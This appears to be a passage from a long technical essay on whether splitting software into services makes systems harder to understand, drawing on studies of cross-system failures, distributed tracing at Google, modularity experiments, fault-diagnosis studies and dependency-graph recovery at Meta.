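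The repairs seldom fixed the underlying problem. For the compressed files, Spark's developers changed the check from "at least 0" to "at least –1", but any other program that reads the same files may still crash on them. Of the 115 failures that developers repaired in code, 46 received only an extra check or better error handling, and in all but one of the 115 the developers changed the calling system. Tang and colleagues also generated 422 test values, wrote them through one interface of Spark or Hive and read them back through another, which exposed 15 further discrepancies in recent versions. The developers acknowledged nine but confirmed only two as bugs. They pointed out that a change of settings would resolve others, but this offers little reassurance because Spark's SQL component alone has more than 350 settings.

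Later work has looked more at how trouble spreads and persists than at how often boundaries cause it. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026), for example, tests for faults that spread between components and then sustain themselves. *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (2025), a case study of Carbon Health, reports that the company, which runs medical clinics and health-records software, recorded over 100 incidents in five years while its architecture changed dramatically. The company would have had some incidents anyway, so the total doesn't show how many the decomposition caused.

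*How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) reports an experiment on how well service boundaries contain faults, in which researchers put bugs into OpenStack, a set of services for running a cloud. In 37.5% of the failures, the damage spread to another service. The spread varied a lot by service. Bugs in the networking service damaged resources that other services managed, while no error spread from the storage service to the computing or networking services.

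### Replies

Defenders of services reply that monoliths have hidden interactions too, as Parnas's first index program did. In the Mars Polar Lander, a false touchdown signal reached the engines through a variable that one routine set and another acted on much later. No network was involved, and the program appears to have been a monolith already.

Dividing a system can also reduce the number of interactions. Dulac and colleagues credit this for the safety of American air traffic control. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and they limited what passes between them, such as when one controller hands over an aircraft to another. Aircraft also stay far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a way to make systems safer, when engineers can often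 simplify and decouple them instead. The shop could similarly decouple deliveries by putting bookings in a queue, where they can safely wait for an hour. It can't do this for a payment while the customer waits at the screen.

The difficulty at a boundary may also be easy to locate. In 79 of the 115 repairs that Tang and colleagues studied, developers changed code written to deal with one specific other system, and 68 of those changes were in dedicated "connector" modules, which make up less than 5% of the code. An auditor with little time would do well to start there. Most of the 120 failures (89) involved a crash or something like it, and the researchers thought that these were not particularly harder to diagnose than other failures. They note, however, that people are more likely to notice and report a crash than a silent error.

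None of this evidence compares a divided system with the same system undivided. Fowler wrote that the only real comparison would be with how a team would have done with a monolith, and he doubted that anyone would settle the matter even after many years. Xu and Sun (2024) state in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that as subsystems become smaller and simpler, their interactions grow more complex and diverse. That is plausible, but it is the impression of researchers who study interaction failures, not a measurement.

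The idea that complexity only moves, and never shrinks or grows, is therefore too strong. Readers of Parnas's second program didn't have to learn something that his first one required, while the shop's programmers had to deal with lost replies and half-finished orders, which they hadn't faced before. Still, the view is right that inspecting every component against its own specification doesn't establish that the whole system works, because the specifications may disagree or omit something that matters only when the components run together. This holds for modules in one program as well as for services, but a network boundary also removes guarantees that had ruled out some errors.

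Services have one advantage here, since engineers can log every message between them and join the entries into a trace. A trace would settle many disputes about order 1041. It would help less with Google's outage, because the log would show that the monitor sent a zero and the quota system received it correctly. To find the cause, an engineer would also have to know that nobody was using the monitor any more and that the quota system treated the zero as a forecast.

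## The view that it depends on what is recorded between the parts

Someone who holds the third view can accept most of the critics' case, including that decomposition moves the difficulty into the calls between services. But those calls are easy to record. A program usually keeps no record when one module of a monolith calls another, whereas a call between services sends a message over a network, and the code that sends it can record when it left, where it went and how long the answer took. How easy a decomposed system is to inspect then depends on these records.

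Recording every call also adds relatively little delay when the calls cross a network. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to do this. Its software took about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to open and close the record of one piece of work, not counting the time to write it to disk. That hardly matters for a remote call that takes a millisecond, but it would make a function call inside a monolith, which may take a few nanoseconds, dozens of times slower.

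### Following order 1041

A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one unit of work in one service and gives its start, its end and its parent, the span that caused it. For the customer whom the shop charged twice, the four services would produce a trace like this:

1. The click reaches the checkout without a trace identifier. The tracing library in the checkout creates one, a random number long enough that two requests will almost never share it, and opens the first span.
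2. The library keeps the trace identifier and the number of the current span alongside the work on this order.
3. When the checkout calls the payment service, the library adds both numbers to the message.
4. The library in the payment service reads them and opens a new span, with the checkout's span as its parent. The bank doesn't run the shop's tracing software, so the payment service records its call to the bank from its own side.
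5. Each service writes its finished spans to a file on its own machine. A background program sends them on, so the customer doesn't have to wait for it.
6. A collector gathers the spans that share a trace identifier and attaches each to its parent. The spans can arrive in any order.

Suppose the checkout waits up to 2,000 milliseconds for an answer and then tries again. The tree might look like this, with times in milliseconds after the click:

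```

start     end
1  checkout: place order                      0   2,590
   ├─ 2  payment: charge card                25   2,325
   │     └─ 3  call to bank, approved        30   2,315
   ├─ 4  payment: charge card             2,025   2,425
   │     └─ 5  call to bank, approved     2,030   2,415
   ├─ 6  stock: reserve item              2,440   2,470
   └─ 7  delivery: book van               2,480   2,570
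```

The checkout sent the first charge at 20 milliseconds and timed out at 2,020. The bank was slow but approved the charge, and the payment service finished 305 milliseconds after the timeout. By then the second charge was under way, and the bank approved that too. An engineer can see from this tree that the first charge was slow rather than lost, which the checkout had no way to detect.

To use the tree, the engineer has to find the one for order 1041, which the customer complained about, but nothing in the six steps stores an order number. Google's system recorded the name of each operation but not the contents of the messages, because these might include private data that engineers shouldn't see. Programmers could attach notes, called annotations, to a span. If nobody at the shop attached the order number, the trace exists but the engineer can't easily tell which one it is.

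The times also need care because they come from machines whose clocks disagree. If the clock in the stock service runs 50 milliseconds slow, span 6 will seem to start at 2,390, before the checkout sent its request. Sigelman and colleagues' tools relied on the fact that requests and replies are always sent before they are received. If the checkout sent its request at 2,435 and received the reply at 2,475, the stock service must have done its work between those times.

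A service that doesn't pass the identifier on causes more of the trace to be lost. If the delivery service puts each booking in a queue, and the program that empties the queue doesn't support tracing, the tree ends at the queue. A reader can't see from it that the order went any further. Huye and colleagues found gaps in Meta's traces too.

### What Google built and why

Google's web search showed why a company might need such a system. A single query could involve thousands of machines and many services, including ones for advertisements, spelling, images and news. Sigelman and colleagues gave three reasons why an engineer who noticed slow searches might not be able to guess which service was responsible. The engineer might not know which services were in use, since teams added and changed them from week to week. Nobody was an expert on the internals of every service. And many applications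 shared services, so one application could slow down another.

Sigelman and colleagues wanted tracing to cover nearly everything and run all the time, because unusual behaviour is often hard to reproduce. They also thought a system that relied on every programmer's cooperation would soon break. So they put the tracing code into a few libraries that almost all of Google's programs already used, which handled remote calls and passed work between threads. The core was under 1,000 lines in C++ and under 800 in Java. Of several thousand applications, 73 needed manual help to pass the identifiers along, and a very small number couldn't be traced at all because they used other ways of communicating. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that Google's unusually uniform software made this easier.

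Other researchers had recorded only the messages, without identifiers, and used statistics to work out which belonged together. This works with unmodified programs, but it needs more data and is less precise.

About 200 engineers used Dapper's web interface on a typical weekday. The team rebuilding a service that reviews advertisements found queries going to the main copy of a database when a read-only copy would have worked and used fewer resources. It also found calls that ran one after another unnecessarily, often in code that other teams had written. The team estimated that Dapper's data helped it improve response times a hundredfold.

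The work on web search is better evidence for the third view, because it concerns the sort of problem that critics of decomposition have in mind. Sigelman and colleagues report that even the most experienced engineers "routinely guess wrong" about why a search was slow. The traces revealed many resource-intensive query patterns caused by unintended interactions between services. These were often easy to correct, but hard to identify before Dapper. This is the builders' own account of their system, with no comparison group. They also wrote that Dapper had generally been more useful for performance problems than for finding faults, which matters to the shop because a double charge is a fault.

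Google's engineers also used traces to check security rules, such as whether programs that handle sensitive data communicate only with authorised ones. Sigelman and colleagues thought that this gave greater assurance than audits of source code. Traces record what a program did in practice, including things an auditor might overlook. But Google recorded only a small share of its requests, so the absence of a forbidden call from the traces did not prove that none had happened.

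### Which requests to record

Google left most requests out because tracing all of them slowed the programs down. Sigelman and colleagues measured the effect on a group of web search machines:

| Requests traced | Change in average response time | Change in requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
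| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The experimental error was 2.5% for response time and 0.15% for requests handled, so the last two rows show no clear effect. The first production version traced 1 request in 1,024, chosen at random. Even after this sampling, Google produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks. To limit storage, the collection system discarded more of the data. It converted each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the spans whose number fell below a threshold. All the spans of a trace share an identifier and therefore a number, so thousands of machines could keep or discard whole traces without coordinating.

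Sigelman and colleagues argued that sampling did little harm in busy services, because any notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. Whether that holds depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose the shop grows until it takes 1,000 orders a second, or 86.4 million a day, and records traces for 1 in 1,000 at random. If 1 order in 10,000 has a double charge, there will be 8,640 double charges a day, and the traces will include about 9 of them. Nine examples are plenty for an engineer trying to work out the cause. The engineer can also use them to estimate the total at about 9,000 a day, give or take 3,000.

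If the fault affects 1 order in 10 million, it still happens between eight and nine times a day, but it will appear in the traces only about once in 116 days. If the shop keeps traces for two weeks, the chance that it has at least one trace of the fault at any given time is about 11%.

Sampling is also much more useful to the engineer than to the customer. Nine traces may be enough to explain the fault, but they identify only nine of the 8,640 people owed a refund. The chance that the shop recorded order 1041 is 1 in 1,000. Complaints, disputes and audits tend to be about a particular case, so a sample that is good enough for improving performance may be useless for them.

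Smaller systems can avoid the problem. Sigelman and colleagues noted that services receiving dozens of requests a second can handle tracing every one. Google was also changing its software to aim for a set number of traces per second, so that services with little traffic would record a larger share of their requests.

Another method, called tail sampling, is to decide which traces to keep after the outcome is known. Every service records every request, and the collector holds the spans until the order has finished. It then keeps all the traces that failed or took too long, and a small random share of the rest. If the shop keeps the trace of every order that took over two seconds, it will have the traces for order 1041 and nearly every other double charge, however rare, because double charges all follow a timeout.

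This saves storage but not the work of recording. Dapper's spans averaged 426 bytes. At that size, seven spans for each of 1,000 orders a second come to about 3 megabytes a second, or 258 gigabytes a day, and all of it has to reach the collector, including the traces that are then discarded. Holding each trace for 30 seconds would take about 90 megabytes of memory. The shop could manage that easily, but Google had many systems in which a single trace contained thousands of spans. Its web search machines slowed by 16% when they traced everything. A large company also needs several collectors and has to send all the spans of one trace to the same one. Each collector needs a time limit and will miss any span that arrives after it.

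Someone also has to decide in advance which outcomes are worth keeping traces of. The software counted order 1041 as a success because the bank approved both charges, the stock service reserved the goods and the van was booked. A rule that kept only the traces of failed orders would have discarded this one.

### A common standard, and its cost

Google could put tracing into a few libraries because it wrote them. Most companies run software from many suppliers in several languages, and the identifiers are useful only if all of it passes them on in the same way. The open-source project OpenTelemetry supplies shared libraries for this, along with a collector and agreed names for the data. It covers traces, logs and metrics, which are measurements over time such as errors per minute. It began in 2019 as a merger of two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, according to CNCF's *Cloud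 Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). A company that uses OpenTelemetry can change the tool that stores and displays its records without rewriting its programs.

CNCF, a foundation that looks after open-source software for cloud computing, moved OpenTelemetry to its highest maturity level in May 2026. It reported that more than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies had contributed to the project, and that interest in using it to record the work of AI systems was growing. In Grafana Labs' *Observability Survey*, which collected 1,363 responses from October 2025 to January 2026, half the respondents used OpenTelemetry for traces. Grafana Labs sells monitoring software and found respondents through its own website, newsletters and events, and at conferences, so the figure for software companies in general is probably lower.

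Companies spend a lot on keeping and searching these records. Datadog (2026), which sells tools for this, reported 603 customers paying at least $1 million a year, up from 462 a year earlier. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $1.20 billion, up 35% from a year earlier, and it expected about $4.5 billion for the year. According to Zacks Equity Research's *Datadog Q3 Earnings & Revenues Surpass Estimates, Both Rise Y/Y* (2026), Datadog had about 33,500 customers, and the 4,860 that paid at least $100,000 a year accounted for 91% of its recurring revenue. That is roughly $900,000 a year for each of the large customers and $15,000 for each of the others. These figures are only a rough guide to what an organisation spends, because they include some security products and many companies run their own tools or buy from other vendors.

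Half of Grafana Labs' respondents expected to spend more in the following year. Asked about their biggest concerns, 38% chose complexity and overhead, 34% the difficulty of picking out useful signals, and 31% cost. Elastic, another vendor, published a survey in which 97% of organisations had run into unexpected observability costs, and 67% did so regularly. Vendors have reason to publicise such problems because they sell the remedies. Still, the complaint about complexity poses a problem for the third view, because the collectors, storage and search tools are themselves a distributed system that somebody has to understand.

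### Two meanings of observability

The software industry calls all this observability, a term from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced it there around 1960. In his sense, a system is observable if someone who knows the laws by which it changes can calculate its entire internal state from its outputs over a limited time.

The state of a trolley rolling along a track at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position and its speed. If a position sensor reads 3 metres and then, a second later, 5 metres, the trolley is at 5 metres and moving at 2 metres a second. The trolley is therefore observable with a position sensor. If the sensor measures only speed, it will always read 2, and the trolley could be anywhere on the track.

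There is an exact test for linear systems like this one. Write the state as a column of n numbers, *x*. Let the next state be *Ax* and the sensor's reading *Cx*, where *A* and *C* are grids of known numbers. The system is observable exactly when the rows of *C*, *CA*, and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ include n independent rows. For the trolley n is 2, and two rows are independent if neither is a multiple of the other:

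```
A = [1 1]        position sensor:  C = [1 0]   CA = [1 1]   independent
    [0 1]        speed sensor:     C = [0 1]   CA = [0 1]   the same row twice
```

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, for how far they can work out what a running system is doing from the data it emits. Theirs is a matter of degree, where Kalman's is yes or no. A bigger difference is that Kalman's definition requires *A* to be known, so anyone who can apply the test already has a complete model of how the system behaves. They understand the system and are testing whether they can also inspect it. Nobody has such a model of a shop with four services, and engineers often turn to the records because they lack one, hoping that inspecting the system will make up for not fully understanding it.

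That hope leads to the further claim that good records let engineers ask questions nobody foresaw. Older monitoring depends on counters that somebody chose in advance, such as the number of failed charges per minute. Such a counter can raise an alarm, but engineers can't use it later to find out whether the failures had something in common. They can find out by searching stored spans. After the first complaint, an engineer at the shop could search for every order with two approved charges, even though nobody had thought to look for such orders when the shop installed tracing.

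Dapper offers some support for this view. Its users built tools that its designers hadn't planned, including one that accounted for computing resources and one that checked that sensitive services communicated only in permitted ways. Engineers built a display of which applications were sending the most traffic between Google's data centres in less than two weeks. Sigelman and colleagues partly credited their decision to open the trace store to all Google developers.

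However, the engineer can answer an unforeseen question only if the spans contain the relevant data. To check whether the double charges all involve one bank, for example, the spans must include the bank's name. Recording everything costs money and may expose private data. Searching can also be slow. The advertisement review team wanted to search its annotations interactively but had to run a batch job over the stored traces or read them one at a time.

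### What happened, and why

Critics can accept all of this and still object that a trace shows what happened, but not why or what would happen next. The trace of order 1041 shows that the bank took 2.3 seconds to approve the first charge, but not why it took that long. Sigelman and colleagues conceded the point about causes. They wrote that Dapper was good at finding which part of a system was slow, but not always enough to find the root cause, since a request may be slow only because others were queued ahead of it. Those other requests have their own traces only if the system recorded them.

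Grouping requests causes a related problem. Some services save up several requests and handle them together, for example to write to disk once instead of five times. Since each trace has a single identifier, Dapper attributed all the work to one request, and the others appeared to have taken no part in it.

Sigelman and colleagues suggested recording more, such as the length of a service's queue on each span, so that a reader can see that order 1041 waited behind 400 others. They also mentioned paired sampling, which records two requests that overlap in time and compares their delays throughout the system. Comparing many traces can help too. Most of the unusually slow searches at Google had run into network trouble at a step that held up the whole response, and this pattern pointed engineers to a likely cause that no single trace would have established. Sigelman and colleagues reported that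 Dapper's data often narrowed a performance investigation to a service that engineers could then examine with other tools, and that Dapper was sometimes enough by itself.

This is a fair answer to the question of why, at least where somebody recorded the relevant facts, but it is much weaker on what would happen next. A reader can learn from the trace of order 1041 that the checkout tries again after two seconds. The trace doesn't show that the checkout would have stopped after a third attempt, because the second one succeeded. It also doesn't show that the payment service will call the bank up to three times for each request, because the bank answered the first time. Both limits are in the code. The shop might collect millions of traces on ordinary days without any order reaching either limit, and the first to do so could come on the day of the sale.

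## What studies of programmers and diagnosis have measured

Parnas relied on his own judgement when he called his second index program easier to understand. Other researchers have since timed programmers and counted their mistakes. Some gave people modular and monolithic versions of the same small program, others tested the interfaces of services, and one group measured how long engineers took to find faults in systems built from many services.

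### Reading and changing modular code

Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, ran the experiment closest to Parnas's claim, nine years after he made it. They gave 48 experienced programmers eight versions of one program and a 20-question quiz about it. The versions covered one monolithic design and three with different kinds of module, each with and without comments. One modular design used abstract data types, which hold some data and let other modules reach it only through functions, as Parnas's line storage does. Readers of this design did significantly better than readers of any other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Because it also did better than the other modular designs, the result supports Parnas's particular way of dividing a program more than division in general, though it rests on about six readers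 per version.

Korson and Vaishnavi ran four experiments in which seven people from industry and nine students modified programs of about 900 lines, some modular and some monolithic. In *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (Shape of Code, 2019), Derek Jones reanalysed the published times. He found that the effect of modularity was about twice the difference between people, although he had long told audiences that no programming technique made as much difference as the person using it. The ratio was still 1.5 after he left out two participants who did very badly. He also wondered whether the experimenters had deliberately tangled the monolithic versions.

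*Verification of Results in Software Maintenance Through External Replication* (Daly, Brooks and colleagues, 1994) repeated one of Korson's four experiments, using only students, and found no significant difference between the modular and monolithic versions. According to the discussion on Shape of Code, the monolithic version still took longer on average, but the gap was only about half the standard deviation between participants. Differences in skill don't easily explain why the two studies disagree, because Daly's students were slower than Korson's participants on the modular program and faster on the monolithic one.

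A more recent experiment measured both how well students changed code and how well they understood it, and the two results differed. Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge (2023), in *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding*, gave 40 students half an hour to change the order in which a Java program listed some names. Half received a design in which a single line near the top of one file set the order. The other half received a design with fewer classes, in which ten lines in the middle of a 65-line method set it. The students then answered four questions about which parts of the code ordered and displayed the output.

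| | More modular design | Less modular design |
|---|---|---|
| Students who made the change successfully | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average number of questions right, out of 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Students with all four questions right | 7 | 11 |
| Of those, students who made the change | 7 | 3 |

Neither difference is firmly established. If modularity made no difference, the probability of a gap in success this large would be 3.8% by the researchers' test and about 8% by Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small numbers. For the questions, the figure was 7%. The less modular design also had fewer classes to choose between, which may have made the questions easier. Still, the pattern makes sense. One student made the change in the modular design but got every question wrong, so a good boundary can let somebody change a program safely without knowing much about it. Parnas expected modules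 to make programs easier both to change and to understand, and these may be separate benefits.

Experiments on related techniques have been just as hard to repeat. In object-oriented programs, a class can inherit code from a more general class, which avoids repetition but spreads the code a reader needs over several places. *A Controlled Experiment on Inheritance Depth as a Cost Factor*, by Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, found that programmers maintained equivalent programs faster when the programs had fewer levels of inheritance, but an earlier group had reached quite different results. Results on design patterns, which are standard arrangements of code for common problems, have also been hard to repeat. FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance* lists three replications of an experiment comparing patterns with simpler code, of which two had mixed results and one failed.

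### Reading the interface of a service

Programmers who use another team's service usually read its interface, not its code. Bogner, Wójcik and Zimmermann (2024), in *How Do Microservice API Patterns Impact Understandability?*, tested whether six common design patterns make interfaces easier to understand. For example, the error report pattern adds a description in words to a bare error code, and the request bundle pattern lets a caller delete four products with one request instead of four. The 65 participants, 28 students and 37 professionals, each answered 12 short questions online, half about interfaces that used a pattern and half about equivalent interfaces without it. Most finished in about 15 minutes.

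The researchers combined accuracy and speed in one score:

```
score = correct × (1 − time taken / longest time anyone took)
```

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the slowest participant took 200 seconds, a right answer in 40 seconds scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0 regardless of time.

Five of the six patterns raised the score significantly, all except the request bundle. The parameter tree, which arranges related data in nested groups, had the largest effect. It raised the average score by 0.66 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen answer from someone who saw the parameter tree would score higher than one from someone who didn't about two times in three. The other four patterns raised the average by 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations, which the researchers called small. With those patterns, the answer would score higher about six times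 in ten.

Results also varied between the two questions for each pattern. In one question, 67% of participants answered correctly with the parameter tree and 17% without. In the other, everyone answered correctly either way, but those with the tree took five seconds longer. In one question on the API gateway, a single entry point that passes requests to the right service, 80% answered correctly with the gateway and 97% without. The gateway version still scored slightly higher because people answered 13 seconds faster, but it would be worse for an auditor, who cares more about correct answers than speed.

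This experiment shows that a service can be easier or harder to use depending on how its team writes the interface. It can't settle whether services are easier to understand than a monolith, because both versions of every question showed the interface of a remote system, and nobody read the code behind an interface or followed a request through several systems. In an earlier experiment that Bogner and colleagues describe, which was closer to real work, 69 students extended a system built from services, with or without design patterns. The group with patterns was 12% more efficient on average, but the difference was significant for only one of three tasks.

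### Finding faults in running systems

The best evidence on diagnosis comes from *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (2018), by Zhou, Peng and colleagues. They interviewed 16 engineers at 12 companies about 13 systems, which ranged from 50 to more than 1,000 services. The engineers described 22 faults and estimated how many hours each had taken to find and repair, checking their estimates with colleagues and against the companies' records.

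Faults that involved one service took 8 hours on average, compared with 20 for two services, 40 for three and 41 for more than three. (These averages are based on the times listed for each fault. The paper's own summary gives 9.5 hours for one service and 48 for more than three.) The rise from one service to three fits the view that decomposition moves the difficulty into the calls between services. But the groups differ in more than the number of services. The seven single-service faults included a price in the wrong format for French readers and a wrong column name in a database query, which would be quick to repair in any architecture.

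Ten of the 22 were interaction faults, caused by missing or wrong coordination between services. The engineers thought such faults were particular to microservices. For these ten, the time also depended on which records the engineers used. Some searched plain logs, others used software that gathers the logs in one place and charts them, and a few used traces.

Zhou and colleagues then recreated all 22 faults in TrainTicket, a system of 41 services that they had built for booking train tickets. Six graduate students who knew the system looked for the faults. For each fault, the researchers randomly assigned a different student to each kind of record. A student could give up on any step after two hours. The table gives the average time for the ten interaction faults.

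| Records used | In the companies (hours) | In the laboratory (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logs | 45 (5 faults) | 5.8 |
| Searchable logs with charts | 35 (3 faults) | 4.2 |
| Traces as well as searchable logs | 20 (2 faults) | 3.0 |

The company figure for traces covers only two faults, so it is weak evidence on its own. The laboratory results are stronger, because the student with traces was the fastest of the three on all ten faults. Each combination had only one student, so some of those results could reflect which student got which fault, but probably not all ten.

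Traces helped with one fault, in which a VIP customer who cancelled a ticket received too small a refund because one service had failed to pass her login details to the next. The student with plain logs and the student with charts both noticed a low refund rate in the food service and suspected it was the cause. The third student, who had traces, saw that the cancellation had also called a configuration service, which the other two had not considered. That service's log contained a general refund rate as low as 36%, which led the student much closer to the cause.

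Even with traces, interaction faults took the students longer than faults inside one service. The seven faults inside one service took 1.3 hours on average with plain logs, while interaction faults took more than twice as long with the best records. For four of the seven single-service faults, nobody needed anything better than plain logs.

The students all failed to diagnose the same two faults, whatever records they had. In one, a program's memory limit conflicted with its container's limit, so the container software sometimes killed the program. In the other, a misplaced encryption setting slowed many services at once. Both faults were in the machines' configuration, which the messages between services don't show.

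Zhou and colleagues also tried a tool that compares the trace of a failed request with that of a successful one and highlights the differences. On nine interaction faults, the average time fell from 3.2 hours with ordinary traces to 2.1. For one of these faults, the comparison showed no difference until the student added part of a service's internal state to the record, namely which region's tickets an administrator was examining. This supports the view that the answer depends on what engineers record, but the student had to guess which state mattered, and most services have a great deal of it.

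When people used plain logs, they took about eight times as long to diagnose interaction faults in the companies as in the laboratory. Traces in the comparison involved up to 22 services or states and at most a few thousand events, but Zhou and colleagues note that an industrial trace can contain tens of thousands to millions of events. They thought people would need software to suggest which parts of such a trace to examine.

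### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model can read far more of these records than an engineer can, and several groups now test whether models can find the cause of a failure. OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, contains 335 failures from three business systems, with about 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. For each failure, the model may have to identify the component where it began, the time it began and the reason. Claude 3.5, the best model in the original tests, solved about 11% of the cases using an agent designed for the task. That model dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

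Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't settle the dispute about decomposition, because all the failures come with extensive records and no model has to diagnose the same failure in an undivided version of the system. A high score would still be relevant to the third view, since it would mean that records too large for people to read had become usable. Experiments with human readers don't show whether modular code is easier for a model to understand. A person benefits from a small module partly because short-term memory is limited, and a model that can take in a whole program at once may benefit less.

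### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people try to understand or debug a monolith and a microservice version of the same system. One of the nearest studies, Barzotto's *Avaliação dos impactos da decomposição de uma aplicação monolítica para microsserviços* (2022), compared a financial institution's code for withdrawing money before and after its move from a monolith to services. The services scored better on modularity and used less memory and processing power, but the modularity scores were calculated from the code, without testing readers. Another, *Comparing 2D and Augmented Reality Visualizations for Microservice System Understandability* (Abdelfattah, Cerny and colleagues, 2023), tested 20 developers on which TrainTicket services depend on which, using either a flat diagram or a three-dimensional one on a phone or tablet. Novices found dependencies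 as well as experienced developers did with the three-dimensional version, but both groups were looking at the same architecture.

An experimenter could plant the same faults in the split and consolidated editions of Fagbola's banking platform and time how long matched groups of engineers take to diagnose them. The engineers would need experience in both styles. The experimenter would also have to decide which records each group gets, because giving one group traces and the other only a log would test the records as much as the architecture.

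The measurements support fairly narrow conclusions. Programs of 900 lines are probably smaller than the size at which Parnas thought a flowchart stopped being good enough. A failure to find a benefit at that scale is only weak evidence against him, and a benefit there doesn't show how large it would be in a system of a million lines. Half-hour tasks also leave out what long-term maintainers gain from knowing a system, and the students in Tempero's experiment had never seen their program before. The evidence on traces has the fewest of these problems, because Zhou and colleagues took their faults from real companies and the laboratory results agree in direction with the engineers' estimates. It shows that better records speed up diagnosis in systems made of services, but not whether the same engineers would have found the fault sooner in a monolith, or whether the fault would have occurred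 there at all.

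## Whether the actual structure of a large system can be recovered

The six students who searched TrainTicket for faults already knew the system and its 41 services. Engineers at a large company often don't know which services handle a request, so they need a service dependency graph, a map with services as points and a line wherever one service calls another. Anyone who works on the shop could draw its map from memory, with lines from the checkout to payment, stock and delivery, and from payment to the bank, but software has to draw a map of thousands of services.

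The structure of a monolith is easier to recover. To build the program, a compiler has to find nearly every function call in it, so a tool can list which modules call which, except for calls chosen at runtime. Nobody compiles the shop's four services together, so engineers have to get the list some other way.

### Three ways to draw the map

One way is to read the code and the configuration files. Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, found 13 free tools that do this and got nine of them to run. They tried the nine on 17 open-source Java applications for which hand-checked diagrams existed, and compared them by F1, a score that penalises both missed and invented items:

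```
precision = correct items reported / all items reported
recall    = correct items reported / all real items
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The best single tool scored 0.86 overall, and a combination of four tools reached 0.91. A tool would score 0.86 if, for example, it reported 50 items for an application that has 50, and 43 of them were correct. Schneider and colleagues explain that services are easier to detect than the connections between them, because the files used to deploy an application usually list its services. A connection may be a direct call, a message left in a queue, or an automatic step such as a service registering itself in a directory.

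The 17 applications were small, with 385 connections in total, about a thousandth of the number that Huye and colleagues reported at Meta, where programmers also use 16 languages. Code also contains calls that never run. If the shop stopped using a courier two years ago and nobody deleted the code, a tool that reads the code may still show a connection to the courier.

Another way is to watch the network. Every message carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, so a program on each machine can record which service contacts which without any change to the services. However, the addresses often change on the way. Suppose the checkout and payment services run in containers on two machines, and each has the private address 172.17.0.2, valid only inside its own machine. When checkout sends a message to payment, checkout's machine replaces the sender's address with its own. When the message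 arrives, payment's machine replaces the receiver's address with payment's private one. An observer at any single point therefore cannot see the private addresses of both services.

Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, deal with this by adding an identifier to one packet of each connection as it leaves a machine. The receiving machine reads the identifier, or ignores it if it doesn't have their software. The method also works on encrypted connections, unlike tools that need to read a message's contents. In most of nine tests it found every dependency and reported no false ones, but the test systems had only 16 to 34 dependencies each. A company can instead put a small program beside each service to handle all its traffic. Landau and colleagues cite measurements in which such programs increased processor use by up to 92% and made calls up to 185% slower,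 and any service without one leaves a gap in the map.

Watching a system can also miss rare calls, because they may not happen while anyone is watching. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports a method that recorded events in the core of the operating system and recovered 32 connections among 20 services in three minutes. The researchers had written the services themselves and sent each a steady stream of requests, so almost every connection was equally busy. They say they have no evidence about paths that run rarely. If the shop's checkout consults a fraud-checking service only for orders above £1,000, three minutes could easily pass without such an order.

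The third way is to join traces. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) gives the procedure:

1. Find the service that recorded each span.
2. Link each span to its parent.
3. Draw a line from the parent's service to the child's service.
4. Merge duplicate lines across all the traces.

Applying this to the trace of order 1041 gives lines from the checkout to payment, stock and delivery. The two charges become one line. The bank is missing because the spans for both calls to it belong to the payment service. An engineer would have to get the bank's name from the notes on the span, if anyone had recorded it there.

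Traces also leave out any service that doesn't record them. Huye's 2026 dissertation, *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, reports that only a quarter of 12 interviewed practitioners used tracing in their applications. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) notes that engineers can spend hours adding a few dozen lines of tracing code to one component, and that many automatic fault-finders can identify a service as the cause only if it appears in the graph. If the real cause is in a service without tracing, these tools will name the wrong service or none. *TORAI* (2026) describes a method meant to find causes even when some or all traces are missing. It uses logs and measurements such as error rates, which engineers can collect without changing the code.

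### Meta's map in December 2022

The most detailed published description of a very large system's structure comes from Huye and colleagues' study of Meta. They mapped the system from 22 months of logs, from March 2021 to 21 December 2022, which recorded which services existed and which ones communicated. They used the logs because these covered every deployed service, whereas Meta's traces were only a sample.

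On the last day, Meta had 18,500 active services running as over 12 million copies, called instances. Most services were simple. The median service offered one operation and had four callers. But a store of passwords and keys had 14,084 callers, and the main web service, a single program older than Meta's microservices, offered 11,359 operations and ran as 557,000 instances.

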